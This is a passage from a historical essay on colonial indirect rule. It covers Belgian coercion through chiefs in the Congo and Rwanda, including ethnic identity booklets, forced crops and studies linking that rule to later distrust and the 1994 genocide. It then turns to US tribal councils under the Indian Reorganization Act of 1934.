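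The change came slowly in Aruwimi, a northern district about twice the size of Belgium. Van Oost and Henriet found in *After Red Rubber* that one company there, the Compagnie du Lomami, had more agents in 1908 than the state had officials in the whole district. The company's men still toured villages with rifles to demand rubber, and the work may have become even harsher because fewer vines were left. Officials objected, and in some cases confiscated ammunition or withdrew permits for armed escorts. But in April 1910 the district commissioner himself led an attack on villages around Lokilo that had refused to collect rubber. His troops reportedly killed 167 men, women and children. Three days later King Albert, Leopold's successor, gave a speech in Belgium praising a more dignified kind of colonization.

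Historians generally agree that little changed in practice before the First World War. Roes judges that Belgium gradually curbed the worst physical abuse but never gave up coercion. Van Oost and Henriet add that officials now reported violence and argued about which kinds were legitimate, although this did little to help the people of Lokilo.

The Belgians also turned chiefs into a regular layer of government. Yelengi (2005) lists five main colonial decrees on chiefdoms, from 1891 to 1957. The 1906 decree divided the country into chiefdoms, each under a chief whom the administration appointed. The May 1910 decree made chiefs help collect taxes, keep order, supply men for public works and report anything unusual. Every African had to belong to a chiefdom and needed an official's permission to leave it, so subjects lost the right to move away from a bad chief just as chiefs took on more duties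 to the state.

Officials created chiefs quickly to fill the new system. Aruwimi had 55 chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and sub-chiefs in 1912, and some sub-chiefs soon tried to displace the chiefs above them. Officials later combined small communities into larger units called "sectors", which became more common after a decree of 1933. Custom still determined who headed a chiefdom, but the administration appointed the head of a sector from among its council members, following the council's preference where possible. According to the Flemish magazine Streven, the number of chiefdoms fell from 1,070 in 1933 to 432 in 1956, while sectors rose from 383 to 509. In neighboring Rwanda, by contrast, Belgium could work through a single kingdom.

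### Cotton and the chief's bonus

In 1917 the administration introduced compulsory farming for two days a week. Belgium's textile industry wanted its own supply of cotton, which soon became the most important compulsory crop in the north and in parts of the south. From 1921 the state divided the cotton-growing areas among twelve companies. Each got the exclusive right to buy the cotton that people in its zone had to grow, so farmers could not look for a better price. Unlike Abir, these companies did not get the land or its products.

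In *Rural Society and Cotton in Colonial Zaire* (1997), the historian Likaka uses archives and interviews with former growers, policemen and chiefs to trace how the punishments developed. The 1917 decree set no penalties, but officials punished people anyway. In 1918 the penalty became seven days of hard labor and a fine of 200 francs. A 1933 decree halved the fine, and in 1942 the maximum prison term rose to a month. Policemen and cotton supervisors also whipped people in their fields, sometimes in front of their families. Whipping was a legal punishment inside prisons from 1931 to 1959. At Buta prison in 1953, the 1,044 inmates received an average of three lashes each.

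The government set up African courts in 1926 to settle disputes between Africans. In the cotton districts, these courts also tried people for planting late, leaving weeds or refusing to harvest. The provincial council of Orientale, in the northeast, admitted in 1955 that the courts had become "institutions of repression".

Chiefs passed seeds and instructions to village headmen, who put people to work. In return, the chiefs paid no tax and did no forced labor. They received a bonus from labor recruiters for the men they supplied, and could use recruitment to get rid of opponents. They also earned a premium on every kilogram of cotton their people brought to market.

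In the 1930–31 season, Chief Gilima in the Uele-Nepoko district received 21,000 francs in cotton premiums. A household growing cotton there made as little as 66.50 francs after tax, so his premiums equaled the earnings of about 316 such households. The fine for failing to grow cotton was 200 francs, about three years of such a household's earnings. A French canton chief also gained from what he collected, but a Congolese chief could increase his income by making the same people work longer.

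In the 1940s, people in the Lomami district sang that the chief was the worst person of all, because without him the white man would not have known what they were doing. The white man was somewhat more to blame than the song suggests, since he set the quotas and paid the premiums. But the song explains why villagers often hated the chief more than the company that got the cotton.

Many people left secretly despite restrictions on movement. Partly for this reason, the government tried to make cotton more attractive from 1936, with higher prices, more buying posts and gifts such as salt, hoes and, for a few very productive households, bicycles. The companies recovered the cost of the gifts by paying less for the cotton. Compulsion continued into the 1950s.

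### The Pende revolt of 1931

The Pende live in the Kwilu region in the southwest, where the main export was palm oil. Huileries du Congo Belge, a subsidiary of the British soap maker Lever Brothers, had a near monopoly there. Its cutters spent up to three months at a time in forest camps, climbing palms and carrying heavy loads of nuts to the roadside. Weiss, Woodward and Strother write in *Art with Fight in It* (2016) that the company could not have found enough workers at the wages it offered without pressure from officials.

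In the Depression the price of palm nuts fell from 8.3 to 3.3 centimes a kilo, while the head tax went up to 85 francs. Even if the tax had been 85 francs all along, the fall in price would have meant much more work:

- at the old price: 85 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 1,020 kilograms of nuts
- at the new price: 85 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 2,580 kilograms

On May 14, 1931, a Belgian official named Burnotte came to the village of Kilamba with a company recruiter to collect taxes and find workers. He told the chief to supply palm cutters. The men refused and fled, so Burnotte arrested most of the women and had his messengers seize pigs, goats and chickens. Another recruiter, Collignon, raped one of the captives. Her husband, Matemo a Kelenge, later went to the company's factory to demand compensation, the usual Pende way of settling a wrong, and the staff beat him. Collignon then complained to the authorities about Matemo.

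Maximilien Balot, the official who went to investigate on June 8, was also supposed to collect taxes. He brought only one soldier and a few messengers. Matemo met him with about thirty men. Balot shot and wounded one of them, and the others killed Balot. They cut up his body and sent the pieces to the chiefs of several villages. The revolt spread quickly to neighboring peoples, partly because the territory of Kikwit had only six soldiers and because several officials ran away.

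Taxes and wages only partly explain the rising. A religious movement called Tupelepele had been growing among the Pende since 1930, and Encyclopaedia Africana's *MATEMU, a KELENGE* describes the movement's promise that the ancestors would return and the Europeans would leave. When the officials fled, the prophecy must have looked true. Weiss and his coauthors think that hardship and religion both mattered.

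Troops took several weeks to organize and more than three months to defeat the rebels, who had only bows, arrows and spears. The troops' commanders had orders to refuse any surrender until the Pende returned every piece of Balot's body, and soldiers tortured prisoners, some of them to death, to find the missing parts. Belgian reports put the Congolese dead at about 550, which Weiss and colleagues consider too low. Encyclopaedia Africana gives more than 4,000. A senior magistrate, Eugène Jungers, investigated and blamed both officials and company men, but the government ignored most of his recommendations about individuals.

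*Elusive natives* (Henriet 2015) describes a less dangerous form of resistance, in which people in the company's Leverville concession avoided forced labor by exploiting gaps between the company, the state and the chiefs. The chiefs themselves could not evade demands this way. When the chief at Kilamba could not produce the cutters, Burnotte took the women hostage. Mbundu a Gamoni, a chief who held a government medal, fled in panic when the rebels attacked Balot. The Belgians later arrested him for "handing over" Balot to his subjects and whipped him almost to death.

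## Belgian rule through Tutsi chiefs in Rwanda

In the Congo, Belgium had to create many of its chiefs. In neighboring Rwanda it found a kingdom with a court, armies and chiefs, and decided to rule through them. But it reserved nearly all the chiefs' posts for the Tutsi, about one-sixth of the population, and recorded in writing who was Tutsi and who belonged to the Hutu majority. In the late 1950s Belgium switched its support to the Hutu, and a revolution removed the chiefs and the king.

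### The kingdom and its overlapping chiefs

The Nyiginya kingdom expanded from a small area in central Rwanda, mostly through war. Reyntjens (2018), in *Understanding Rwandan politics through the longue durée*, puts its forces at about thirty armies with 12,000 fighters by the end of the eighteenth century. The armies were also administrative units, and eventually everyone under the court's control belonged to one. King Rwabugiri, who reigned from about 1860 to 1895, was at war two years out of every three and sent chiefs into regions that had mostly run their own affairs. Kinyaga, in the southwest, came under direct royal administration only toward the end of the century, according to Newbury (1974) in *Deux lignages au Kinyaga*.

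In much of central Rwanda the king appointed three chiefs over the same people. The land chief collected crops and labor, the cattle chief supervised pastures and took dues on herds, and the army chief raised fighters and looked after his men's interests at court. Their territories overlapped, and they often competed for the king's favor. Some of the land chiefs were Hutu.

Two kinds of obligation tied ordinary people to the powerful. Under *ubuhake*, or cattle clientship, a patron gave a client protection and the use of a cow in return for services and loyalty. The protection could matter more than the milk. Both Hutu and poorer Tutsi became clients. *Uburetwa* was work that a farmer did for a chief in return for access to land. It spread under Rwabugiri and fell only on Hutu. *The Cohesion of Oppression* (1988), Catharine Newbury's study of Kinyaga from the villagers' point of view, calls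 it the most hated of the services people owed their chiefs.

Hutu, Tutsi and the much smaller Twa group spoke the same language and belonged to the same clans. Tutsi typically herded cattle, Hutu farmed, and Twa hunted or made pots. Most Tutsi were not rulers. Children took their father's label, but over several generations a Hutu family that prospered could come to count as Tutsi, and a poor Tutsi family could come to count as Hutu. In colonial archives, Vervust (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*, found people whom some neighbors could call Hutu because of their descent and others could call Tutsi because of their wealth.

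### Three chiefs become one

Germany claimed Rwanda in the 1890s and protected King Musinga, whose rivals disputed his right to the throne. German troops spent years crushing revolts against him in the north. The court therefore gained effective control of much of the country only with European help. Belgian troops took Rwanda in 1916, and Belgium later held it under a League of Nations mandate.

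A 1917 ordinance left King Musinga his political and judicial powers, under the supervision of a Belgian resident. The Belgians then took these powers away one at a time. He lost the right to put people to death, had to accept freedom of religion, and needed Belgian approval to appoint chiefs.

Between 1926 and 1931 the Belgians merged the three chiefs' posts into one, grouped scattered holdings into compact chiefdoms, and put subchiefs under each chief. (Lugard had regrouped the fiefs of Kano's courtiers in much the same way.) They also dismissed Hutu chiefs and sent Tutsi from the center to govern regions that had never had such rulers. Reyntjens considers the Tutsi monopoly complete by 1930. In 1931 the Belgians deposed and deported Musinga, who had resisted the missionaries. They and the Catholic Church chose his son Rudahigwa to succeed him, ignoring the traditional rules of succession.

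Having three chiefs had given farmers some protection, though officials saw the arrangement as a muddle. A man whose land chief demanded too much could ask his army chief, who might enjoy embarrassing a rival, to take up the case at court. An *ubuhake* patron could also intervene. After the merger, one chief allotted land, called people out to work, collected tax and judged disputes. A farmer could still look for a patron, but the only one powerful enough to help was often the chief he wanted to complain about.

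Under the old system, having three chiefs could mean facing three sets of demands, and patrons expected something in return for their help. Rwabugiri's chiefs had been harsh well before the Belgians arrived. But competition among chiefs had restrained them without anyone planning it, and Belgium put little in its place. Reyntjens writes that people had no recourse at all when either the chiefs or the Belgians violated their rights.

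### The racial theory and the schools

Belgian officials justified Tutsi rule with the "Hamitic hypothesis", a European theory that a superior race from Ethiopia or farther north had brought civilization to the rest of Africa. They believed the Tutsi were descended from this race and were natural rulers. The theory outlasted the policy, and in the early 1960s the anthropologist Helen Codere still described Tutsi herders as "Ethiopoid in race" and the Hutu as the group that did menial work for them.

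The theory was also convenient for a government with few officers, since it implied that Rwanda already had a ruling class. The Catholic missionaries known as the White Fathers had come to a similar view in a different way. *The White Fathers Mission In Rwanda 1900-1932*, by Linden, describes how their first converts were mostly poor people looking for powerful patrons, while Bishop Hirth wanted to convert the chiefs instead. Léon Classe, who returned to lead the mission in 1922, warned the administration that removing the Tutsi would lead to anarchy and communism. Belgian officials had hesitated over whom to rely on, and his advice helped them decide.

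The most important school for training future chiefs was at Astrida, now Huye. It opened in 1932 with 45 Tutsi and nine Hutu students, according to the political scientist René Lemarchand. Most other Hutu who wanted an advanced education had to enter a seminary, and few government jobs were open to them afterward.

In 1959 Tutsi were about 17 percent of Rwanda's people but held 43 of its 45 chieftaincies and 549 of its 559 subchieftaincies, or 98 percent of the posts, according to Gérard Prunier's *The Rwanda Crisis* (1995). These posts employed only about 600 men, however, and data from the mid-1950s that Vervust cites show no significant difference in income or access to food between ordinary rural Hutu and Tutsi. Most Tutsi therefore gained little from the monopoly, but the label it gave them later made them targets.

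### Labor dues, taxes and coffee

Belgium reduced the number of days of work that a chief could demand under *uburetwa*, but applied the obligation to each adult man instead of to the lineage, a group of related families. This could cancel out the reduction. For example, a lineage with six adult men that sent one of them for two days in every five would have owed 146 days a year. If each man instead had to work one day in seven, the lineage would owe about 313.

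The state also wanted labor for itself. In Mulera, in the north, every healthy man owed 15 days of work a year by 1928, and officials recorded the days on individual work cards. The obligation covered Tutsi as well as Hutu, but in 1931 chiefs in the district of Gabiro kept asking whether Tutsi, or people who owned cattle, really had to work. The local administrator thought the rich should be able to pay someone to replace them, as rich Belgians had once done to avoid military service.

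Taxes began as a head tax on men, with a supplement for cattle owners. In some places Tutsi paid a higher rate, and near Zaza in 1918 an official planned to give the chief half a rupee of each payment to make up for lost income. Chiefs could also face violence over taxes. In March 1920 an official named Hanard came to collect taxes at Mibirizi, in the southwest. When a minor chief called Alfredi said he did not have a franc, Hanard had him beaten and kicked him in the chest. Alfredi then found thirteen men who paid.

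In 1931 the government made coffee a compulsory crop. Chiefs had to meet a quota for each village and forced Hutu farmers to do the work. *Culture and Contracts* (Blouin, 2021) quotes an account in which the Belgians told the chiefs, "you whip the Hutu or we whip you". Chiefs had good reason to pass the pressure on, because they could be dismissed by the Belgians but not by their subjects.

### Identity booklets and the ten cows

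Belgium first registered only the men who owed tax. In 1931 it began keeping cards on all men and their families. Each card had a line for "race", and the person's entry also went into an identity booklet. Historians date the first booklets anywhere from 1926 to 1935. A surviving official model from 1944 has "Mututsi Muhutu Mutwa" printed on it, along with spaces for the holder's clan, height, taxes and the print of his left little finger. Women had no booklet of their own, so officials entered them in their husband's or guardian's.

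Vervust found no support in the colonial archives for the popular story that the Belgians made anyone with ten or more cows a Tutsi and everyone else a Hutu. Detailed surveys of individual hills in the late 1920s list Tutsi with three or five head of cattle, and Hutu with ten, eighteen and even forty.

The claim that owning ten cattle made someone Tutsi seems to come from a tax rule. For several years in the 1920s, owners of ten or more cattle paid extra tax, though one district set the line at five. A 1923 report from Gatsibo counted "taxable Batutzis or owners of more than 10 cattle heads", and people repeating this could easily have dropped the word "taxable". Officials used cattle in these rules because they could not tell who was rich from who was Tutsi. Some scholars still found a cattle rule plausible. Filip Reyntjens wrote in 1985 that the 1956 census had counted owners of at least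 fifteen cows as Tutsi. The hill surveys are much older than that census, so they cannot rule out such a practice in the 1950s, but nobody seems to have produced an instruction ordering it.

Officials apparently relied on what people and their chiefs told them, which left room for ambition and spite. In Nyanza, the royal capital, the share of Tutsi fell by about two percentage points in 1936 because nobles had pushed several families "of dubious origins" into the Hutu category. In 1953 an administrator complained that many newly rich Hutu around Astrida had registered as Tutsi. The Belgians treated this as cheating, though successful families had always done the same under the older standard. Some people also bought Tutsi papers.

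Some people could still change groups despite the booklets, but a family that rose or fell in status now had papers listing its old group. People in outlying regions who had never thought of themselves as Hutu or Tutsi had to pick one. The 1956 census found 16.6 percent Tutsi, 82.7 percent Hutu and 0.7 percent Twa. Early European estimates had put the Tutsi at 1 to 5 percent because they counted only the elite.

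### From the Bahutu Manifesto to the republic

By the 1950s the seminaries had produced a small group of educated Hutu with few prospects. In March 1957 nine of them, including the journalist and former seminarian Grégoire Kayibanda, published the Bahutu Manifesto. They blamed the country's problems on the political monopoly of one "race", the Tutsi, which had become an economic and cultural monopoly as well. They asked for land reform and for access to schools and public office.

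The manifesto also called for keeping the ethnic labels on identity papers, because without them nobody could prove discrimination. Tutsi leaders wanted to abolish the labels, and King Rudahigwa had said that nothing distinguished a Hutu from a Tutsi. The manifesto's concern was reasonable, since a ruling group that holds 98 percent of the posts benefits if nobody can count them by ethnicity. The court was also inconsistent about ethnic differences. In 1958 a group of elderly courtiers declared that their ancestors had conquered the Hutu and that the two groups therefore had no basis for brotherhood.

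Rudahigwa had abolished *ubuhake* in 1954 and divided the cattle between patrons and clients. But patrons kept control of most of the pasture, so many former clients who now owned cows still depended on patrons for grazing.

The Catholic Church shifted its support from the Tutsi to the Hutu before the Belgian administration did. Younger missionaries, many of them from modest backgrounds, sympathized with the Hutu, and Kayibanda edited a Catholic newspaper. In February 1959 Archbishop André Perraudin wrote in a pastoral letter that one race largely held wealth and political power. Belgian officials were losing patience with a court that wanted early independence. The United Nations was also pressing them to prepare the country for self-government, and elections would favor the Hutu majority.

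Rudahigwa died suddenly in July 1959, and the court installed his half-brother without consulting the Belgians. On November 1 young Tutsi attacked Dominique Mbonyumutwa, one of the few Hutu subchiefs. A false report of his death spread, and Hutu bands began burning Tutsi houses. The new king's supporters struck back by killing Hutu politicians. Officials counted about 200 deaths, though the real number was probably higher.

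The booklets already mattered by November 11, when a White Father near Runaba watched two armed men demand a householder's papers. His neighbors insisted he was Hutu. The booklet identified him as Tutsi, but someone had crossed out both "Hutu" and "Tutsi" several times. The neighbors argued that this made the entry unclear, and the men left without destroying the house.

Belgium put Colonel Guy Logiest in charge. He openly favored the Hutu and appointed more than 300 of them as chiefs and subchiefs in place of Tutsi who had fled, died or lost their posts. In the local elections of 1960, Kayibanda's party, Parmehutu, won 2,390 of 3,125 seats, and elected mayors took over from the chiefs. Parmehutu's leaders declared a republic in January 1961, with Belgian consent, and about 80 percent of voters rejected the monarchy that September. Rwanda became independent in July 1962. By then more than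 100,000 Tutsi had left the country.

The revolution gave villagers elected local leaders, at least for a few years, but it did less to change how local leaders behaved. Reyntjens cites parliamentary reports from 1964 and 1968 that mayors and governors had taken on many of the old chiefs' attitudes. By 1965 only one party was fielding candidates, so voters could no longer remove it.

### How much did Belgium create?

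The argument over where Hutu and Tutsi came from is also an argument over who is to blame. In one version, which usually favors the Tutsi, the groups lived in harmony until Europeans invented the division. In the other, Tutsi conquered and enslaved the Hutu centuries ago, and Europeans only reinforced the existing division.

Jan Vansina's *Antecedents to Modern Rwanda* (2004) is hard to reconcile with the first version. Vansina, a historian who drew on hundreds of oral accounts, concludes that an absolute division between Hutu and Tutsi was replacing an older and finer scale of social rank in the second half of the nineteenth century, before colonial rule. *Rwanda's Popular Genocide* traces some cultural distinctions between the region's peoples back to around the beginning of the second millennium, though these did not necessarily involve domination.

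Newbury also starts with Rwabugiri, whose chiefs imposed *uburetwa* on the Hutu of Kinyaga. In her account, people came to see themselves as Hutu largely because chiefs treated them as Hutu. Colonial rule then armed the chiefs and increased what they could demand. Shared oppression eventually united the Hutu enough to rebel.

Mamdani's *When Victims Become Killers* (2001) argues that Tutsi had been an identity tied to power, and that the Belgian reforms turned it into a race. Elsewhere in Africa, indirect rule usually divided people into tribes, each supposedly under its own chiefs. In Rwanda, the Hutu had Tutsi chiefs, whom the state officially described as foreign. Hutu could therefore think of themselves as natives and of all Tutsi, including the poor, as settlers.

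This explains why the propaganda of the 1990s treated Tutsi as invaders, which a history of labor dues cannot explain. In 1992 the politician Léon Mugesera told a crowd that Tutsi should go back to Ethiopia by river. Propagandists were now using the theory that Belgium had used to justify Tutsi rule as a reason to expel them. But Mamdani may overstate how thoroughly race replaced older ideas. Vervust found that officials and chiefs in the 1920s and 1930s often cared more about wealth than descent, and that nobles still decided who counted as a real Tutsi.

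This evidence suggests that Belgian rule hardened the Hutu–Tutsi division more than it created it. But the single all-powerful chief and the near-total Tutsi monopoly on chieftaincies were new, as was the written record of each man's race.

### The coffee quota and trust today

Blouin tested whether forced labor under Tutsi chiefs still affects relations between Hutu and Tutsi. The coffee quota was the same for every village, but it changed little where farmers already had good reason to grow coffee. For each place, Blouin used soil and climate data and colonial prices to calculate:

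relative return = value per hectare of the best other crop ÷ value per hectare of coffee

If coffee was worth 100 francs and the best alternative 60, the ratio is 0.6, and farmers would have grown coffee without being forced. If the alternative was worth 120 francs, the ratio is 1.2, and a chief would have had to force them. In digitized colonial documents, references to whips and compulsory labor are more common for districts with a ratio above about 0.975, so Blouin treats these as the forced-labor districts. In those districts, Hutu who already grew some coffee were the most likely targets.

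In 2013 he brought together 869 farmers from 143 villages in Rwanda and Burundi, which Belgium had governed together. In one exercise, a player received 600 Rwandan francs, about a day's wage, and chose how much to pass to a stranger sitting opposite. The researchers doubled that amount and the stranger decided how much to return, so passing more suggests more trust.

Hutu whose grandparents had grown coffee in a forced-labor district offered Tutsi about 20 percent less than other Hutu living in the same district today did, but they offered fellow Hutu no less. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to choose Tutsi as partners for a cooperative task. Tutsi with the same kind of family history showed no similar drop in trust, which suggests that coffee farming in unsuitable places is not the cause, though the sample included few Tutsi. The results are similar in Burundi alone, so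 the Rwandan genocide does not explain them.

The study also found that Hutu families from forced-labor districts were much less likely to have moved away, probably because officials restricted migration there.

The study's weakest point is its measure of forced labor, which Blouin inferred from crops, prices and what people remembered about their grandparents' fields. He also chose the cutoff of 0.975 by looking at the documents, and he had to infer who was Tutsi in Rwanda from eligibility for a fund for genocide survivors, because researchers there usually cannot ask about ethnicity. Most of these errors would make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. The study provides good evidence that coercion through Tutsi chiefs left distrust behind, but weaker evidence of how much.

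### The old kingdom and the genocide of 1994

In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led mostly by the sons of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement in 1993 and agreed to share power. After someone shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane on April 6, 1994, hardliners in the government and army organized the killing of the Tutsi. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people, including Hutu who opposed the hardliners. About three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi died. Killers at roadblocks picked out their victims by checking identity cards, which Rwanda had continued to issue with ethnic labels after independence.

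In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, Heldring (2019) uses obedience to explain why more people took part in the violence in some places than in others. Where the precolonial kingdom had ruled longer, he argues, people had more time to get used to obeying the state. They should therefore have joined in more when the government ordered killing, and rebelled less when it wanted order.

He measured how many years before 1897 the kingdom had annexed each of 50 old districts, and compared 1,449 modern localities:

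violence = β₀ + β₁ × (years under the kingdom) + controls + error

Violence here means the number of people whom community courts later prosecuted for organizing the genocide or for violent crimes, as a share of the 1991 population. The average is 8 percent. Areas that had spent a century longer under the kingdom had rates about 3 percentage points higher, after adjusting for region and for distance to the capital and the borders. Also adjusting for the Tutsi share of the population hardly changes this difference, which comes more from ordinary participants than from organizers.

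Places that the kingdom conquered early might already have been different. Heldring therefore also predicted the date of annexation from distance to Nyanza, an early royal capital that no longer mattered much by 1994. This method gives a larger increase of 8 points, enough to double the average. In the surrounding years, 1990 to 1993 and 1995 to 2000, the same extra century goes with 37 percent fewer violent incidents. The abstract of the published version, Heldring (2020), reports less violence only for the years before the genocide.

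This reversal is the study's best evidence, since a permanently violent place should have been violent in both periods. An experiment with 420 people supports the same conclusion. Participants from the older side of an abandoned eighteenth-century border were more likely to follow a rule that cost them money, even when nobody was watching. Their birthplace mattered more than where they now lived, which suggests they learned the habit at home.

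Obedience could also distort the measure of violence. The courts prosecuted about 508,000 people in the two categories, while the political scientist Scott Straus estimates that roughly 200,000 took part in the killing. If people in long-governed villages cooperated more readily with the government's courts, these villages would have more prosecutions for the same amount of violence. Heldring reports that his results hold with another source of data on violence, which reduces this worry. Geography is also a problem because the rebels invaded from the north and the kingdom's heartland was farther south, so the results rely heavily on controls for distance.

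The study provides very little evidence about the effect of Belgian rule, because Belgium set out to govern the whole country uniformly and a comparison between villages cannot detect the effect of something they all experienced. Blouin comes closer to measuring this effect. He finds about 110 more genocide prosecutions per locality in the forced-labor districts, but he does not treat this as a main result because his Rwandan sample came only from areas where genocide had taken place.

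Bal (2024) argues in *Structural Violence in Rwanda* that long-standing structural violence created conditions that allowed the genocide, and disputes the popular view that ethnic hatred was its main cause. Straus's interviews with convicted killers also suggest that hatred alone does not explain the genocide. Many said they had feared the advancing RPF, or had joined because officials and neighbors pressed them to.

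Belgian rule left behind the racial theory, the ethnic labels on identity cards and a grievance that politicians could use, but it did not make the genocide inevitable. Thirty-two years passed between independence and 1994, and the people who planned the killing were trying to keep power during a war they might lose. Burundi had the same colonial government and a similar division between Hutu and Tutsi, but a Tutsi-led army kept control there after independence. In 1972 that army killed at least 100,000 people, most of them Hutu.

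## Tribal councils under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934

The United States governed its Indian reservations directly for about half a century before it turned to indirect rule, whereas Belgium ruled Rwanda through chiefs from the beginning. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 let tribes adopt constitutions and elect councils, but a constitution took effect only if the U.S. secretary of the interior approved it. Tribal councils answered to their voters as well as to the federal government, at least in principle, while Rwandan chiefs answered only to those above them.

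### Agents and allotment

In the 1880s a federal agent ran each reservation for the Office of Indian Affairs, which later became the Bureau of Indian Affairs. He handed out food to people who could no longer live by hunting, and he could withhold it from families that disobeyed him. Congress began paying for Indian police in 1878, and the agent hired and fired them. In 1883 the Interior Department added Courts of Indian Offenses, where Indian judges, usually chosen by the agent, punished religious dances, plural marriage and the work of medicine men. The police and judges came from the reservation, but they were more like a district officer's constables than chiefs, because they enforced federal rules and governed no territory of their own.

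French (2015), in *Sovereignty Reconstituted*, places the agents' growing power within a wider effort to assimilate Indians. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, and the General Allotment Act of 1887 aimed to end their common ownership of land. Officials divided reservations into plots of 160, 80 or 40 acres for individual Indians, who could not sell them for 25 years, and the government opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Indian land shrank from 154 million acres in 1887 to 48 million half a century later, according to History Today's *Native Americans and the Federal Government*. Most accounts put the 1887 figure at 138 million acres, but by either figure Indians lost about two-thirds of their land.

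A few tribes had councils again by the 1920s, sometimes because a company needed a tribe's formal consent. The Interior Department organized a Navajo council in 1923 to approve oil leases. In 1928 the Meriam Report, a survey by a private research institute, found severe poverty on the reservations and blamed federal policy for it.

### Collier's African model

John Collier, a former social worker, had campaigned since the early 1920s for the land rights of the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico, whose communal life he admired. President Franklin Roosevelt made him commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933. In a statement printed in Literary Digest's *A New Deal for the American Indian*, Collier named two "fatal weaknesses" of federal policy: the loss of Indian property and the suppression of tribal, social and religious institutions.

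In a 1986 article, the historian Laurence Hauptman traced part of Collier's program to British Africa. Collier admired *Africa View* (1931) by the biologist Julian Huxley, who had toured East Africa and thought well of government through native authorities. The British example suggested that officials could protect communal land, consult anthropologists, and hand over tasks as local institutions showed they could manage them. *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under I. R. A.* (Haas 1947) describes Collier's plan in similar terms, with the secretary giving more power to councils that proved "capable and faithful to their trust." In 1941 Collier endorsed "indirect administration" by name, arguing that it strengthened local democracy.

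Collier wanted elected councils, whereas Lugard's emirs held office by government appointment. But majority voting was no more traditional than appointment in many tribes, where people talked until they agreed or those who disagreed stayed away.

Collier's 48-page draft bill would have moved individual plots back into tribal ownership, set up a special federal court for Indian affairs, and let a tribal community compel the transfer of a federal employee it did not want. Collier and his aides took the bill to ten meetings with Indian delegations, which no commissioner had done before. Many people who owned plots objected to giving them up, and Congress disliked much of the rest. The Act it passed in June 1934 dropped all three proposals. Losing the power over employees probably harmed self-government most, because the secretary could now veto a council's decisions, while the council had no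 control over the local superintendent (formerly called the agent).

### The vote on the Act

The Act ended allotment and extended the federal trust over Indian land indefinitely. Under the trust, the government restricts the sale of the land and usually holds title to it, so that owners cannot lose it to buyers or tax collectors. The Act also authorized up to $2 million a year to buy more land and $10 million for a loan fund, and gave Indians preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs. A tribe could adopt a constitution by majority vote and then ask for a charter as a business corporation. The constitution gave the tribe's council the right to block any sale or lease of tribal land, to hire a lawyer and to negotiate with other governments.

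A legal opinion did more for the councils than this short list of powers did. In October 1934 the department's solicitor, Nathan Margold, concluded that tribes kept every power of local self-government that no law or treaty had taken from them, according to *Testimony of Steven J.W. Heeley, Policy Consultant*. A council's authority to tax or run a court therefore came from the tribe itself, whereas a British native authority had whatever powers a colonial ordinance gave it.

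Between 1934 and 1936, 258 reservations and bands voted on whether the Act should apply to them. By Haas's count, 181 tribes (129,750 people) accepted it and 77 (86,365 people) rejected it. Tribes in Oklahoma and Alaska came under most of its provisions without a vote.

| Reservation | Eligible voters | For | Against | Share of eligible voters in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menominee, Wisconsin | 1,020 | 596 | 15 | 58% |
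| Navajo, Arizona and New Mexico | 15,900 | 7,608 | 7,992 | 48% |
| Flathead, Montana | 1,218 | 494 | 166 | 41% |
| Pine Ridge, South Dakota | 4,075 | 1,169 | 1,095 | 29% |
| Santa Ysabel, California | 122 | 14 | 47 | 11% |
| Klamath, Oregon | 666 | 56 | 408 | 8% |

Nearly half of the eligible Navajo voted for the Act and lost, while 29 percent at Pine Ridge were enough to win.

The first elections gave even more weight to nonvoters. Officials read the Act as applying to a reservation unless a majority of all its adults voted no. Rejecting the Act at Santa Ysabel therefore required 62 votes, so the 61 people who did not vote in effect outweighed the 47 who opposed it. *The Indian New Deal to Tribal Termination* gives different figures for this election but describes the same counting method, and calls many of the elections dubious. The complaint is fair, but the rule lasted only a year. In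 June 1935 Congress decided that a majority of votes cast would determine the result if at least 30 percent of eligible voters took part, and it applied the new rule to elections already held.

Tribes could not reject the Act by staying away from the polls, because it applied if turnout fell below 30 percent or if no election was held. At the Santa Rosa rancheria in California, people refused to hold a vote and came under the Act anyway. A tribe also had only one chance to choose, and by 1947 no tribe could leave or join.

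Haas, who was chief counsel of the Indian Service, blamed the Navajo rejection of the Act on false rumors that the government would confiscate sheep and goats if it passed. The rumors had some basis, since Collier's officials were already cutting Navajo herds to stop overgrazing, and the Act required the secretary to limit livestock to what the land could support. The reductions continued after the Navajo rejected the Act, and their council continued under rules the department issued in 1938.

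### What needed the secretary's approval

By 1947, 93 tribes and bands had adopted constitutions and 73 had charters. The Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes of Flathead were first, voting 549 to 123 for their constitution in October 1935.

The Secretary of the Interior called the election on each tribe's constitution, which then needed his approval to take effect. Tribes also needed his approval for later amendments, their choice of lawyer and the lawyer's fees. A chartered tribe could not sell or mortgage reservation land, or lease it for more than ten years. Many constitutions went further than the Act and required federal approval for certain local laws, such as criminal codes or taxes on outsiders.

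Most charters let a tribe ask to end some of this supervision after a set period, usually ten years. If the secretary refused, two-thirds of all eligible voters could overrule him. On a reservation the size of Pine Ridge, that would have taken 2,717 votes, more than the 2,264 cast at Pine Ridge on the Act.

Much depended on the superintendent. Haas admitted that some superintendents skipped council meetings, kept their plans from council members and behaved like colonial administrators. The Act also required the secretary to show councils the budget estimates for federal projects on their reservations, but officials partly ignored this requirement. Within three years, Senator Burton Wheeler, who had sponsored the Act, wanted to repeal it. *Whose Deal?* reports his complaint that the Act had enlarged the Bureau, although it was supposed to make the Bureau less necessary.

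### Hopi villages and a coal lease

The Hopi live in about a dozen villages on and around three mesas in northern Arizona. In 1935 each village ran its own affairs, often under a religious leader called the kikmongwi, and no council governed them all. The Hopi accepted the Act by 519 votes to 299. Collier then sent Oliver La Farge, an anthropologist and novelist, to help draft a constitution.

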